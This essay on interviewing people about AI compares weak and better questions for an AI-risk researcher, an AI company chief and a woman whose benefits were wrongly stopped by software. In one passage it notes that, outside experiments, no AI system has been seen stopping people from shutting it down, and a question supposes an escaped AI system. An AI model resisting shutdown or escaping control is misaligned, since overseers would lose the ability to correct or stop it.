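*The Case for Journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes journalism from advocacy. Good journalism "leads with questions rather than answers", and people who only want to broadcast a conclusion may not be suited to it. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, another employee explains that the centre often funds reporting it disagrees with, partly because its own views may be wrong and partly to protect its reputation. If Tarbell placed believers in extinction risk at every outlet, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism. Since Tarbell's donors include people who fear extinction, readers can best judge its claim to lead with questions by the articles its fellows publish.

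Guests often arrive with prepared answers. Media trainers commonly teach them to acknowledge the question briefly, use a linking phrase such as "that's related to", state their message and then expand on it. This works well for the guest, since Rogers and Norton found that viewers preferred a smooth answer to the wrong question over a hesitant answer to the right one. But viewers may never learn what the guest thinks about the point the interviewer raised.

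Katja Grace of AI Impacts recommends nearly the opposite in her essay *talking to journalists*. She listens to the questions and says what she thinks, without much of an agenda. She says she has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists and can think of only about two cases where the result felt unfair or unfriendly. She finds most of the journalists to be sincere people who have a few days to understand a complicated subject. If she is misquoted, she would rather say so publicly than avoid interviews.

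Grace admits that she has no strong reason to think this is safe for other people, or even for her. Journalists may treat her well because she is likeable, or because she has little to hide. One LessWrong commenter on *talking to journalists* thinks she doesn't notice the mockery. Another points to a *New Yorker* article that introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky as "a bearded guy with a fedora". Someone else replies that a snarky but accurate article in a major publication is better for a cause than no article.

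Her approach probably suits a scientist discussing published work. It is riskier for an employee with confidential information or a parent in a lawsuit, who may need to refuse some questions. An honest refusal is better for the audience than a change of subject, because viewers then know which question the guest didn't answer. An interviewer can make openness easier by telling the guest beforehand which subjects will come up, though not necessarily the exact questions. That gives a scientist time to find her evidence.

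### Six minutes with a worried researcher

Suppose a television presenter has six minutes to interview a researcher who says AI could cause human extinction. The researcher left an AI company last year and still owns shares in it. If the presenter asks six questions that take ten seconds each, the researcher has about 50 seconds for each answer, or roughly 125 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Both sets of questions below are invented.

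| Subject | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "What's your p(doom)?" | "If companies and governments carry on as they are, how likely is AI to kill everyone by 2050?" |
| The causal steps | "So is this basically Skynet?" | "What would have to happen, step by step, for that to come about?" |
| The evidence so far | "How scared should we be?" | "Which of those steps has anyone already seen, and which are predictions?" |
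| The strongest objection | "Plenty of experts think this is nonsense, don't they?" | "Police and intelligence agencies already fight criminal networks. Why couldn't they stop an AI system that had escaped?" |
| The guest's interests | "Isn't this just marketing?" | "You still own shares in an AI company. What would happen to their value if governments did what you want?" |
| The remedy | "Is there any hope?" | "Which law would reduce the danger most, and how would it work?" |

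Survey research supports the change to the opening question. Experts answer differently depending on which outcome a question names and whether it assumes countermeasures, so the better version specifies both. It also sets a date, though choosing 2050 is a judgement. A guest who expects the danger by 2030 can say so, and one who thinks the number is a guess should say that too.

The advice to ask for the steps leading to disaster also rests mostly on judgement, though Tversky and Kahneman's work on detailed stories gives a reason to go through them one at a time. If a story has four steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That covers only this route to disaster, and there may be others. A viewer who hears the steps separately can at least decide which one she doubts.

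No experiment shows that asking about evidence informs viewers better than asking about fear, but the researcher can answer "How scared should we be?" with "very" and give viewers nothing to check. If asked what anyone has seen, he could cite the break-in at Hugging Face or the UK institute's hacking tests. He would then have to admit that, outside experiments, nobody has seen an AI system stop people from shutting it down. If he offers the break-in as evidence for the whole story, the presenter should ask what the agents would have needed to do next.

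The objection comes from Jon Bateman's interview with Nate Soares, who conceded part of it and never fully answered the rest. That exchange is only one example, but two kinds of experiment support the better version's wording. Koehler's work suggests that setting experts against each other can make a field look more evenly divided than it is, whereas an objection about the police gives the audience a reason to weigh. In the studies by Mutz and Reeves, rudeness lowered trust but disagreement alone didn't, so the presenter can press the point as long as she is civil. Asking it fourth, so that first-time viewers hear the argument before the objection, is another judgement.

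A question about a guest's interests is better if it starts from a fact the presenter has checked, because the guest can't simply deny it. If the fact is a shareholding, such as Coxon's OpenAI equity, the researcher has to discuss how the shares could either rise or fall. Interests other than money are worth asking about too. In *Why Talk to Journalists*, a reporter who covers AI suggests that sources also want attention for their work and a chance to influence public debate. No study seems to have tested whether viewers judge a warning more accurately after a question like this, so recommending it is a matter of judgement.

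The closing question has the most research behind it, though nearly all of that research is about other subjects, mainly health. In those studies, frightening messages worked better when they included a remedy and information showing that it works, so it is better to ask how the law would work before anyone urges viewers to support it.

A six-minute interview leaves almost no time to ask a question twice. If the researcher talks about something else when the presenter asks about the police, she should repeat the question and drop the one about his shares. She can mention the shares in five seconds when she introduces him.

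### A company chief and a woman who lost her benefits

A company chief has already explained his hopes for AI many times, so the interviewer should ask about decisions only he can justify. The better questions in this table are written for an interviewer who has the test results, evidence of staff objections and the lobbying records in front of her.

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| "What keeps you awake at night?" | "You promised to hold back any model that failed your safety tests. This one failed. Why did you release it?" |
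| "Do you take safety seriously?" | "Who on your safety team objected, and what did you tell them?" |
| "Are you in favour of regulation?" | "You say you want regulation. Why did your company lobby against this bill?" |
| "What will AI do for us in ten years?" | "What test result would make you stop training the next model?" |

The question about the release leaves out "Isn't that putting sales ahead of safety?" because the guest could simply answer no. Experiments on political interviews suggest that open hostility can make a guest's supporters more sympathetic to him, so citing a documented decision and asking why it was made is probably safer than making an accusation. Beyond that evidence, the focus on decisions is a matter of judgement, and it follows the guides' advice to check what a company claims.

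An AI executive may well say that a rival would build the same system anyway. In *Karen Hao on AI Narratives Reporters Should Deconstruct*, a video from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Hao urges reporters to question the claim that AI is inevitable. The interviewer could ask what the executive has offered rivals in return for slowing down together. If the executive has offered nothing, viewers have reason to doubt how hard he or she has tried to reach an agreement.

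The third guest is a woman who lost her welfare payments after software wrongly flagged her as a fraud. She has no press office and has probably never been interviewed.

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| "How did it feel when an algorithm took your money?" | "What happened in the week the payments stopped?" |
| "Are you angry with the company?" | "How did you find out that software was involved?" |
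| "Is AI out of control?" | "What did the benefits office tell you when you appealed?" |
| "What should the government do about AI?" | "Would you let us see the letters?" |

These changes are a matter of judgement. The weak questions are about her feelings, which viewers can already guess, and her opinions on a technology she may know little about. The better ones are about what she witnessed, in the order it happened, and about documents a reporter can use to check her account. She can still talk about her anger if she wants to.

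The share of open questions changes with the guest. In this count, questions that ask for a number or a degree, such as "how likely", are not open.

| Guest | Set | Questions | Open | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Weak | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Researcher | Better | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Company chief | Weak | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Company chief | Better | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Woman who lost her benefits | Weak | 4 | 2 | 0 |
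| Woman who lost her benefits | Better | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The better set has as many adversarial questions for the researcher as the weak set, but he can't answer them with yes or no. Most of the chief's questions become adversarial in the better set, because he has power over other people and can defend himself.

None of the questions for the woman are adversarial, so the reporter has to test her story elsewhere. A guide that GIJN produced with the Pulitzer Center describes a face-recognition app used to hand out emergency food in India. It failed to recognise some pregnant women and nursing mothers because their faces looked different from years-old photographs in government databases. A reporter can confirm a failure like that by checking the records and watching the app in use.

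In the benefits case, the reporter should put the hard questions to the office that stopped the payments and the company that sold it the software. How many people did the system flag last year, and how many of them were entitled to the money? Did anyone check the cases before the payments stopped? If the office doesn't know how many people it wrongly cut off, the story should say so.
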